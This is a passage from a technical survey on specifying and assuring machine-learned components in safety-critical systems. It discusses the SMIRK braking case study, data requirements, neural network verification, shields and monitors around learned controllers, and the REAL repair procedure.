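Engineers can also choose thresholds by comparing what each kind of error costs. The 2022 catalogue by Villamizar and colleagues lists the impact of a wrong prediction among the things to specify, though without a formula. A standard one sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and that of a miss at *C*. If a share *π* of inputs is positive, the expected cost per input is

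*π × (1 − recall) × C + (1 − π) × f*

For the classifier above, with 1 per cent positive inputs, this comes to 0.0006*C* + 0.081. Ignoring every input would give 0.01*C*, and treating every input as positive would give 0.99. The classifier is therefore better than ignoring everything only if a miss is worse than about nine false alarms. If a miss is worse than about 1,500 false alarms, flagging everything is better than using the classifier.

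A limit on expected cost can replace separate thresholds for recall and false alarms. With *C* = 100, a model with a recall of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 0.082 has an expected cost of 0.141 per input. A model with a recall of 0.88 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 has almost the same expected cost, 0.140, although it misses twice as many cases.

Errors of the same kind can also differ in how much harm they can cause. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70, but a count of misread signs would treat the two errors as equal. The hardest step is to assign a number to a miss that could kill someone. Safety engineers often compare such errors by severity and by whether a person can still intervene, without reducing them to one number.

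### SMIRK, a worked specification

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system called SMIRK and publishes the requirements, data and test results. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and the filter does not reject the object.

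The operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads on clear days, with a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

Some of the numbers in the requirements are clearly related to the system's goal. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which probably explains why most of the requirements apply up to 80 metres. However, the team took the required 93 per cent detection rate from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. Other limits came from earlier research on pedestrian detection.

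The limits also fit the team's analysis of the two kinds of error. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't there can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The limits allow SMIRK to miss pedestrians in up to 7 per cent of close images but to produce false positives in only 0.1 per cent.

Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images:

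| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |
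| Error in position within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | not reported separately |

The component does not meet every requirement as written, with or without its filter, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the filtered version meets them all. The requirement in the fourth row allows at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the team tested against a limit of 3 per cent. The filtered version fails the written limit, and the unfiltered version produces too many false positives.

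For the first row, the team divided the number of correctly identified pedestrians by the total number of images, including about 5,900 that contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 per cent on this test set. Dividing by only the images with pedestrians gives the usual recall, which is 99.9 per cent for the network alone and 98.0 per cent with the filter. If more than 7 per cent of the images had been empty, no detector could have met the requirement.

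The term "false positive" also needs care, because the team counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. Most of the false positives that remained with the filter were detections of distant children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been right.

The requirements contain no confidence level, and the number of images is a poor guide to how many independent cases the team tested. The images are frames from 1,848 scripted scenes with pedestrians, all using the same three characters: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. If the scenes were independent and the system had failed in none, they would support a success rate of 0.998. If each character counts as one case, three successes support only 0.37. That lower rate is less alarming than it would be for a real road, because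 the simulated domain contains just eight kinds of pedestrian.

Results for separate groups are more informative than the averages. The network's recall was 0.84 when pedestrians were partly outside the picture, or 0.78 with the filter. Only 1,031 images showed such pedestrians, so they barely affected the total. But the network missed pedestrians in 165 of them, the same number as in all the images of pedestrians within 50 metres, which suggests that nearly every close miss involved a pedestrian partly outside the picture.

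Adding the filter raised the misses for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but those for the businesswoman only from 74 to 87. None of the three figures in the training data was a construction worker, so the filter probably mistook unfamiliar clothing for an unfamiliar kind of object.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It chose them from 2,430 combinations of settings so that every pair, such as a fast car and a child, occurred at least once. SMIRK met its top-level requirement by starting to brake in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. Better recall could not have prevented one of these collisions, in which the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second.

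### Requirements for the data

A test can support a guarantee only if its data resemble the population that the guarantee covers. Based on the data scientists' answers, Vogelsang and Borg suggest that data requirements may become a separate class of requirements. Hawkins and colleagues group data requirements into four categories, and SMIRK's specification includes requirements in each.

| Heading | Example from SMIRK |
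|---|---|
| Relevance | Images show a road from a vehicle's point of view, within the operating domain |
| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 m and at every upright angle |
| Balance | The data represent genders and ages fairly |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

To check completeness, engineers list the attributes that vary within the operating domain and look for combinations without examples. Hawkins and colleagues consider a classifier for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. By the earlier calculation, showing a recall of 0.95 for each combination would take 59 images, or about a million in total, provided the classifier made no mistakes. Mattioli, Delaborde and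 colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, likewise warn that a fully representative test may need millions of samples in the worst case. They recommend restricting the operating domain to keep the number manageable. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most datasets will have gaps, but want engineers to identify and justify them.

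Balance can conflict with representativeness. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. They argue that the developers should have specified the balance between the sexes. But when a condition is rare, a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives the wrong precision unless engineers correct for the real proportions.

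A requirement that data be "representative" still leaves open which population they should represent. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 23 per cent of the population, 27 per cent of pedestrians in accidents and 12 per cent of those killed. Borg and colleagues roughly matched the share of deaths, so children make up 12.5 per cent of SMIRK's data. They then included a higher share of women than among those killed, to reduce a possible gender bias.

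Annotators need rules for labelling because they can record the same object in different ways. If the system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators need to know which point of the body to mark, especially when a car hides half of it. One rule in the AMLAS guidance is to mark the point closest to the roadway. Results can also depend on how annotators settle disagreements. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the specialists discussed their disagreements than when the researchers took a majority vote.

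AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) requires separate datasets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. Developers may not see the verification data, because they could then adjust the model until it passed, which would invalidate the sample-size calculation. AMLAS also calls for verification data that concentrates on difficult but realistic conditions. This helps find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate is not the rate to expect in normal use. To estimate that rate, engineers must either weight the results for each condition by how often it occurs or draw a second, random sample from normal use.

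Finally, developers have to link the data to the requirements they serve. According to Mattioli and colleagues, each requirement assigned to a learned component should lead to a requirement on the model, the data, or both. Borg and colleagues mapped SMIRK's twelve requirements for the component to its data requirements in a table and found no link for two of them, processing speed and the limit on misses in five consecutive images. The missing link makes sense for speed, but the limit on consecutive misses can be tested only on unbroken sequences of images, and none of the data requirements specifies these.

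### Can data specify what they leave out?

All of this is open to the earlier objection about wheelchair users, that a dataset cannot specify people whom nobody thought to include. More images from the same source do not help. Hawkins and colleagues partly concede this, since they hold that data alone can never guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements, and that engineers have to argue separately that the data requirements are sufficient.

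*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes extracting an agreed description of a concept such as "pedestrian" from domain knowledge, independently of the images, and then comparing the dataset and the trained model with it. If the description includes people in wheelchairs and the dataset has none, the comparison reveals the gap. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) tried this by automatically collecting existing knowledge about pedestrians and using it to extend leading pedestrian datasets. Models trained on the extended data met accuracy requirements better than models that relied on brute-force learning. This supports the idea, but the description may also have gaps, particularly for groups that the sources seldom mention.

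Another response to missing data is to narrow what the specification covers. SMIRK's specification excludes people who are sitting or lying on the road, so the lack of images of them does not undermine its stated guarantee. However, the exclusion limits where the system could be used. A real car would need some other way to handle these people, because drivers will still encounter them.

A third approach uses knowledge of causes. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, worked with two Siemens engineers on a detector for faults in the cooling of electric motors. The detector reads temperature, magnetic flux and vibration. In three workshops, the group drew a graph of what causes what. A broken fan blade, for example, makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow, which leads to a cooling fault:

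*vibration ← mechanical fault → reduced airflow → cooling fault*

If mechanical and cooling faults nearly always occur together in the training data, a model could learn to treat vibration as a sign of a cooling fault. It would then falsely report a cooling fault when a mechanical fault causes vibration but leaves the airflow intact. The engineers could therefore use the graph to require, before collecting any examples, that the training data include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault. They could also use it to require that the model not detect cooling faults from vibration alone.

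Room temperature causes a similar problem, since a hot room warms the motor's surface and can temporarily limit cooling even when there is no fault. The group therefore required training data from different room temperatures and an extra sensor to record them. This approach goes further than a list of attributes because it shows why a particular combination matters. It still depends on the engineers' knowledge, and a cause that nobody puts in the graph produces no requirement. Heyn and colleagues describe how to tell when a graph contains enough as an open problem.

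### When the inputs change

SMIRK's test results show that a network can exceed its false-positive limit on new inputs, even inside a simulator. The developers set the network's cut-off at 0.448 to keep false positives to at most 0.1 per cent of images in the development data, where the only non-pedestrian objects were cylinders. The rate rose to 0.42 per cent with spheres and cones, and was 0.21 per cent with cubes and pyramids. The filter brought both rates below the limit but caused the extra misses.

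If only the mix of known conditions changes, engineers can recalculate the guarantee from results for each group. With the filter, SMIRK missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture and, assuming that all of these were close to the car, about 3.1 per cent of the other close ones. Let *w* be the share who are partly outside the picture. The miss rate reaches the 7 per cent limit when

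*0.22w + 0.031(1 − w) = 0.07, so w ≈ 0.2*

This share was about 1 per cent in the test set. The guarantee would therefore still hold if the share rose tenfold, but not if it rose twentyfold. The calculation doesn't cover conditions without results, such as night or rain.

Heyn and colleagues propose using the causal graph again to detect such changes during operation. According to the graph, a motor's vibration should be statistically independent of the room temperature. A monitor could track the correlation between the two and raise an alarm if it becomes too strong, which does not require checking whether the detector's answers were right. But the monitor would miss a change that leaves the two independent. If the company moved the motors to a hotter hall, every temperature reading might rise without becoming correlated with vibration, and the detector could start to fail unnoticed.

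The graph also implies that the detector's answer should be independent of room temperature once the readings from its three sensors are known. Any detector that uses only those readings satisfies this condition, even if it performs badly. Heyn and colleagues suggest a stricter and more useful test, which is to cause faults at several room temperatures and check that the detector finds them equally often. They present their method as a vision for future research and have not yet measured whether data requirements derived this way make a detector more robust, or how reliable the monitors are.

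## Which exact conditions can still be imposed on or around a learned component?

Some conditions on learned components allow no errors, unlike a performance guarantee, which allows some and holds only for the kind of inputs that the engineers tested. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that nobody can specify the correct output for every input except in trivial applications, so these exact conditions are weaker than the goal. Engineers can impose some of them on the component itself and enforce others with an ordinary program placed around it.

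### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes writing partial specifications for learned components. A partial specification has a precondition on the input *I* and a postcondition on the input and the output *F(I)* together:

*for every I: if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post*

A complete specification permits exactly one output for each input, while a partial one may permit several. Nobody can completely specify "pedestrian", but engineers can still impose a necessary condition, such as requiring that anything the detector labels a pedestrian be less than 8 feet tall. The earlier description of an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a sufficient condition.

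| Condition *C* | Formula |
|---|---|
| Necessary | F(I) = yes ⇒ I satisfies C |
| Sufficient | I satisfies C ⇒ F(I) = yes |

The two formulas have the same form as permission and obligation in KAOS. A necessary condition limits when the detector may answer "yes", and a sufficient condition determines when it must. Each therefore rules out only one kind of error. A detector that always answers "no" satisfies every necessary condition, and one that always answers "yes" satisfies every sufficient condition. The height rule can remove a lamp post from the detections, but it can't add a child the detector missed.

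Even the height rule holds only "with high likelihood", according to its proposers, and a man carrying a child on his shoulders might break it. Checking the rule also requires the object's height, which can't be determined from a single image unless another source, such as a radar, supplies the distance.

An invariant is a change *g* to the input that must not change the answer:

*F(g(I)) = F(I)*

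For example, moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right, or adding snow to the scene, should make no difference. As with Hu and colleagues' consistency requirement, engineers can check an invariant without labels, but a detector that ignores its input satisfies every invariant. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes these ideas as additions to a car safety standard and does not measure how much they improve a detector.

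### Constraints on combinations of outputs

Some constraints concern only the output, so a program can check them without a sensor. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, describe a set of 22 driving videos with 41 possible labels for each object and 243 logical rules about which labels can occur together. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once:

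*¬(red ∧ green)*

Researchers trained six leading video models on this data. The models score each label separately and return every label whose score passes a cut-off, so nothing ensures that the returned labels satisfy the rules. At every cut-off the researchers chose, at least 89 per cent of the predictions broke one or more rules. The training labels also broke some of the rules, for instance by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

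Their second example is a patient's risk of developing diabetes within *n* years, which must increase with *n*:

*if n > m, then risk(n) > risk(m)*

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each horizon from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a large health study. Logistic regression and random forests broke the rule for around 20 per cent of patients, while neural networks and XGBoost, another common method, broke it for over 99 per cent. Random forests broke it least often but were the least accurate at the five-year horizon, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

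Designers can build such rules into a model so that no output can break them, whatever the input, without having to prove anything about the learned weights. For example, a risk model could predict the additional risk for each year, allow only positive values, and add them up. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite neural networks with logical rules built into their structure.

Enforcing a rule does not make the answers correct. A model that gives every patient the same rising curve satisfies the risk rule, and a model that labels a red light "green" satisfies the traffic-light rule. Enforcement can also hide an error. Suppose a model scores a red light 0.6 for "red" and 0.7 for "green". With a cut-off of 0.5, it returns both labels, and the car's planning software could treat the contradiction as a sign of error. If the model must choose one label, it may return only "green".

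### What a solver can prove about a network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can ask whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. A verifier is a program that searches for such an input and, if it can show that none exists, has proved the property. The most studied property is local robustness. For an image *x₀* that the network correctly assigns to class *c*, the network must give the same answer for every image whose pixel values all lie within *ε* of those in *x₀*:

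*for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then class(x) = c*

Neural network verification still uses preconditions and postconditions almost unchanged. Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, where each task consists of a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

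*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a small example to show why the choice of bounding method matters. Two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y₁ = x₁ + x₂* and *y₂ = x₁ − x₂*, and the next computes *z = y₁ + y₂*. The simplest method records only a range for each number. It gives −2 to 2 for *y₁* and *y₂*, and therefore −4 to 4 for *z*. In fact *z* = 2*x₁*, so *z* lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method therefore can't prove that *z* ≤ 3, but a method that keeps its bounds as formulas in *x₁* and *x₂* can.

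If the bounds are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again on each one. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is also a limit.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists verification tasks for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters, photo classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million, and one image classifier with 138 million. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. The shrunken networks classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Research teams and companies proposed all these networks as tests, and a tool that runs out of time on a task scores nothing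 for it, so the networks' sizes do not show that verifiers solved every task. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for a large classifier from the photo benchmark by storing its weights across two graphics processors.

Such a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the running network rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could therefore both count as correct for the same task. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to meet the precondition exactly, but results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

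For the mine's camera, a robustness proof would cover very little. The transformer tasks used an *ε* of 1/255, a single step of brightness on the usual scale, which a person would not notice. Fog alters an image far more. The proof also starts from an existing, correctly labelled image. Robustness does not guarantee correct answers either, since a network that always answers "not high" is perfectly robust. When the water is just below the mark, a small change in the image should change the answer.

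Verifiers can prove more useful properties when a network's inputs are physical quantities. In one task from the aerospace company Collins, a network estimates how long an aircraft component will last, and the estimate must stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. Similarly, if a learned pump controller received the water level in centimetres from a reliable gauge, a verifier could in principle prove that it switches the pump on at every level above the mark. This would prove exactly that a learned agent meets a leaf goal. The same proof is not possible with the camera, because nobody can write "high water" as a formula over pixels.

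### Permissions and obligations at the pump

Suppose the engineers now put a guard between the pump controller and the switch. The guard is an ordinary program that can pass on or refuse each command. The camera's network still supplies the high-water flag, and the mine also has a reliable methane sensor.

| Condition | Kind | What the guard must know | Does it rely on the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
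| Do not start the pump in methane | Permission | Methane reading | No |
| After a start command, the switch is on | Result | Position of the switch | No |
| Do not stop the pump in high water | Permission | Water level | Yes |
| Start the pump in high water | Obligation | Water level | Yes |

The first condition is easy to enforce. When a start command arrives, the guard reads the methane sensor and refuses the command if there is methane, so the network's errors cannot cause a start in methane. To enforce the second, the guard reads the switch after the command and raises an alarm if the switch is still off. If a component produces information instead of moving something, a guard can check the output before anyone uses it and withhold it if it breaks a rule.

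The last condition is harder to enforce. If the network fails to detect high water, the controller sends no command, so the guard has nothing to refuse. The guard would have to detect high water from another source of information and start the pump itself.

The third condition also concerns the water, but the guard can err on the safe side by refusing every command to stop the pump. The pump then runs longer than necessary, which fails the minimality test but doesn't flood the mine. A guard needs no skill to refuse commands, but it may need as much skill as the learned component to meet an obligation. In the police project, software can stop anyone from acting on a flag until an investigator has approved it, but it would have to be a better classifier to flag the passages that the classifiers miss. The same asymmetry applies to rule languages for language-model agents, which a later section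 covers.

Engineers can sometimes replace the obligation with a cruder one whose trigger the guard can observe. For example, a float switch half a metre above the mark could start the pump if the camera has failed to. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls this arrangement a safety envelope. In its example, a programmed component only has to distinguish objects from empty space so that the car can avoid them, and a learned detector identifies which objects are pedestrians. Braking when the detector reports low confidence is a different remedy, because the learned component then supplies the trigger.

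### Shields for learned controllers

When the learned component is the controller, a guard can do more than apply fixed rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a guard called a shield for agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It works during and after training.

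One of their examples resembles the mine. An agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "in the next second", the specification includes:

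*G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)*

*G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))*

The shield also needs a model of the tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed one lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model can be rough as long as it includes everything the real tank can do.

A program then treats the problem as a game between the controller, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses the flows within these limits. It starts with the states that violate the specification and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does, until there are none left to add. The remaining states are safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also defines a safe state as one from which the controller has a strategy that works against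 every behaviour of the environment. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a safe state.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank could lose 3 litres.

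In the second case the shield enforces an obligation, which the mine's guard could not do. The shield can read the tank's level, and the agent must choose "open" or "closed" every second. Doing nothing is therefore an action the shield can forbid, and forbidding "closed" leaves only "open". So the mine's guard is limited more by the missing water reading than by the kind of condition.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way permits everything it safely can, given its model, which corresponds to the minimality test. The guarantee depends on the model, as a classical proof depends on its domain knowledge. For example, if a pipe delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at level 93 could overflow the tank.

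They tested shields on robots in a grid, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. Each shield took two seconds or less to compute in the examples with reported times. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but they found it sooner with one.

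The Seaquest test is the closest to the case of the mine's camera, because the agent, which steers a submarine, sees only the pixels on the screen. The shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out, and stops it from surfacing when it has plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shielded agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. However, the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator. A real submarine would need gauges for them, and if a learned component had to read the oxygen level from the screen, its errors would affect the shield too.

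Newer tools make it easier to build shields where such information is available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, so the user does not have to write or even look at it. The tool then computes the shield once, before training. It can generate the model because a grid world is itself a program. For a physical system such as a mine, engineers still have to model the water and pipes themselves.

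### Working backwards to what perception must get right

If the learned component provides perception instead of control, engineers can calculate what it must get right for the rest of the system to be safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A conventional controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

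They divide the system into two parts. *M₁* contains the controller and the plane's movement, which they can model, and the other part contains the camera and the network, which they can't. They then look for an assumption *A* about the network's estimates such that, for any perception component *N*,

*M₁ ‖ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A*

Here ‖ means the two parts run together, and *P* is the safety property. A component keeps the plane safe if and only if it satisfies *A*. *A* is called the weakest assumption because it requires no more than is needed for safety.

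The analysis first checks that the plane is safe when every estimate is right, which exposes faults in the controller. It then allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that could lead to them. The assumption about the estimates excludes those sequences.

In the smallest version of the model, the plane can be in the left, middle or right band of the taxiway and point left, straight ahead or right, which gives nine possible estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the assumption to derive conditions on single images. If the plane is in the right band and pointing right, for instance, the controller has to turn left. The network may return any of the three estimates that make it do so, although only one is correct.

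These conditions are partial specifications, but they follow from the system's goal instead of from what people know about planes or pedestrians. They also show which errors matter, which an overall accuracy figure does not. In the published error rates, when a plane was in the left band, the network placed it in the middle band 68 per cent of the time. In this model, that error never endangers the plane as long as the heading estimate is right, because the controller still gives a safe command.

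If the network met these conditions on every image, the plane would be safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this for TaxiNet, so engineers can only test the conditions on images for which they know the plane's true position. During operation that position may be unavailable, since the network is used to estimate it.

For operation, they therefore generate a second assumption that mentions only the estimates, and use it as a monitor that aborts the run before an estimate can lead to an unsafe state. The monitor is much smaller than the model of the controller and the plane:

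| Position bands | States in the controller-and-plane model | States in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 |

Generating the larger monitor took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

The monitor can guarantee safety even if every estimate it reads is wrong, because the plane's movement in this model depends only on its starting point and the controller's commands. The estimates determine those commands, so the monitor can use them to work out the plane's actual position even when they are inaccurate. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of band and heading that the plane can safely reach. The plane can't be in the left band and point right, or in the right band and point left, because each turn also moves it one band over. The guarantee relies on the model of the plane's movement. If wind could push the plane sideways, the model would have to include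 that, and the monitor could track the plane's position less precisely and would have to abort sooner.

The guarantee also covers only the plane staying on the taxiway, not reaching its end. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates measured on 11,108 images to calculate how likely the monitor is to abort. For two versions of the network, this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

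An exact check thus covers only what the checking program can observe, or calculate from a model, without relying on the learned component. Engineers can't calculate the water level in the mine from the pump's commands, but they may know how fast water can enter. Suppose an empty mine takes at least 40 minutes to fill to the mark. A guard with a clock can then start the pump every 40 minutes, and the water will never pass the mark if each run empties the mine before the next interval begins. The pump will also run on dry days, and if the engineers let the camera cancel those runs to save power, the mine's safety again depends on the network.

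## What is done when a learned agent falls short of its goal?

When one of their models did badly, the police team decided case by case whether to relabel its data, revise the goal or give the goal to another agent. Bennaceur and colleagues propose a general procedure for such repairs, called REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"). It starts from the relation *D, S ⊨ R*, where *S* now includes the training data, the model, its cut-offs and the control logic around it. If the system fails in a situation it should have handled, the engineers must work out whether the domain knowledge (*D*), the implementation (*S*) or the requirement (*R*) has to change.

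### From a failed run to an obstacle

The engineers first describe the operating domain as a set of scenarios. Each scenario *θ* fixes details such as a pedestrian's size, the direction of crossing and the weather, and a grammar lists the combinations that may occur. A search program runs scenarios in a simulator, favours those that end in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking, and evolves new ones from them. A failure is a scenario for which

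*D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(θ) = true*

Here Φ(θ) means that the scenario is physically plausible and lies within the operating domain. If a car hits someone in fog too thick for its operating domain, the failure is "spurious" and doesn't count against the requirement.

Next, the engineers group the failures and look for a condition that explains each group. Such a condition is an obstacle in the KAOS sense. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's formal method for finding obstacles needs knowledge that engineers rarely have about a neural network, and in REAL they get that knowledge from the failed runs instead. For example, an engineer might never derive "the pedestrian is small" as an obstacle, but is likely to notice it when the car hits every child in the simulation.

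The search can find only conditions that the grammar varies. The published experiments include no dogs, cyclists or falling pedestrians, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search is complete. Because the search favours failures, the share of scenarios that fail does not measure how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic.

### Where to make the repair

Once engineers have identified an obstacle, they can try to restore the relation in three ways. The last column applies each one to the fogged lens in the mine.

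| What changes | Relation to restore | In the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | D, S′ ⊨ R | Train the network on fogged images, or add a float switch |
| Requirement | D, S ⊨ R′ | Accept more cases of missed high water |
| Stated domain | D′, S ⊨ R | Assume that the lens is clean |

Changes to the implementation can affect the data, the model or the rest of the system. Bennaceur and colleagues expect a repair in one place to cause problems in another. For example, lowering a detector's cut-off may prevent collisions but make the car brake unnecessarily. Engineers therefore repeat the search after every repair. Nobody has shown under what conditions this cycle ends, and Bennaceur and colleagues say that in general it may not.

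### The braking experiment

Bennaceur and colleagues tried the procedure on an automatic brake in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network, YOLOv5s, trained on a general collection of images, detects pedestrians, and an ordinary program brakes if the detection confidence is high enough. The car consistently failed to brake for children. Some failures involved adults, including one in bright clothing and others in fog. They grouped the failures by hand into three obstacles (small size, poor contrast with the background and poor visibility) and compared several repairs.

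| Repair | Reported result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking at short distances was still late |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in previously failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures persisted |
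| Graded braking | Child collisions fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs |

Mean average precision is a standard measure of how well object detectors find objects and how accurately they draw boxes around them. The larger network scored higher but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to this delay. That explanation is hard to believe, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Even if the program waited for ten images, the difference would be only about 22 centimetres. The larger network may have recognised the pedestrians too late for some other reason.

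The 1,000 examples made the biggest difference, but it isn't clear what the network learned from them. They came from a dataset made with CARLA, the same simulator that Bennaceur and colleagues used for testing. Before this training, the network had been unreliable even with adults, so it may have needed practice with simulated people as much as with children. Training it on 1,000 simulated adults and then testing it on children would have helped separate the two explanations.

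The result in fog also rests on little evidence. The original fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the test after the repair was the same size, five successes in five runs support a success rate of only about 0.55 with 95 per cent confidence, because

*0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05*

A brake that works half the time would pass such a test about once in 32 attempts.

With only 50 examples, 45 of them for training, the network barely changed. This suggests that engineers can't count on fixing a class of failures by collecting a few dozen examples of it. But Bennaceur and colleagues tried only one set of examples and between 8 and 16 passes through the data, so the result doesn't show that small repairs are useless in general.

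Graded braking did not change the network. The car began to brake gently when the network's confidence reached 30 per cent, and braked fully above 85 per cent. It hit the child in two of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere between about 1 and 26 per cent. The improvement over a car that always hit the child is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. A car that reacts to weak evidence will probably also slow down more often for shadows and signposts. Bennaceur and colleagues had seen a version with altered cut-offs brake unnecessarily more often, but they do not report how often graded braking did so.

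They conclude that the brake needed coordinated repairs at several levels. Their figures only partly support this, because further training alone prevented all the child collisions in the scenarios they report. They say some failures linked to clothing and weather remained, but not how many. The experiment also used one simulator and one learned component, and did not compare REAL with another way of organising the work. A team without REAL might have noticed the child collisions and chosen the same training data.

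### Goals that nobody knows how to meet

REAL diagnoses failures in a working system. Earlier in a project, engineers do not know whether any model they could train would meet the goal. In *Continuous Argument Engineering* (2018), Ishikawa and Matsuno had already observed that logic cannot establish what a learned component will do on untested inputs. They proposed that engineers accept this uncertainty and keep updating the argument for a system's safety instead of completing it once.

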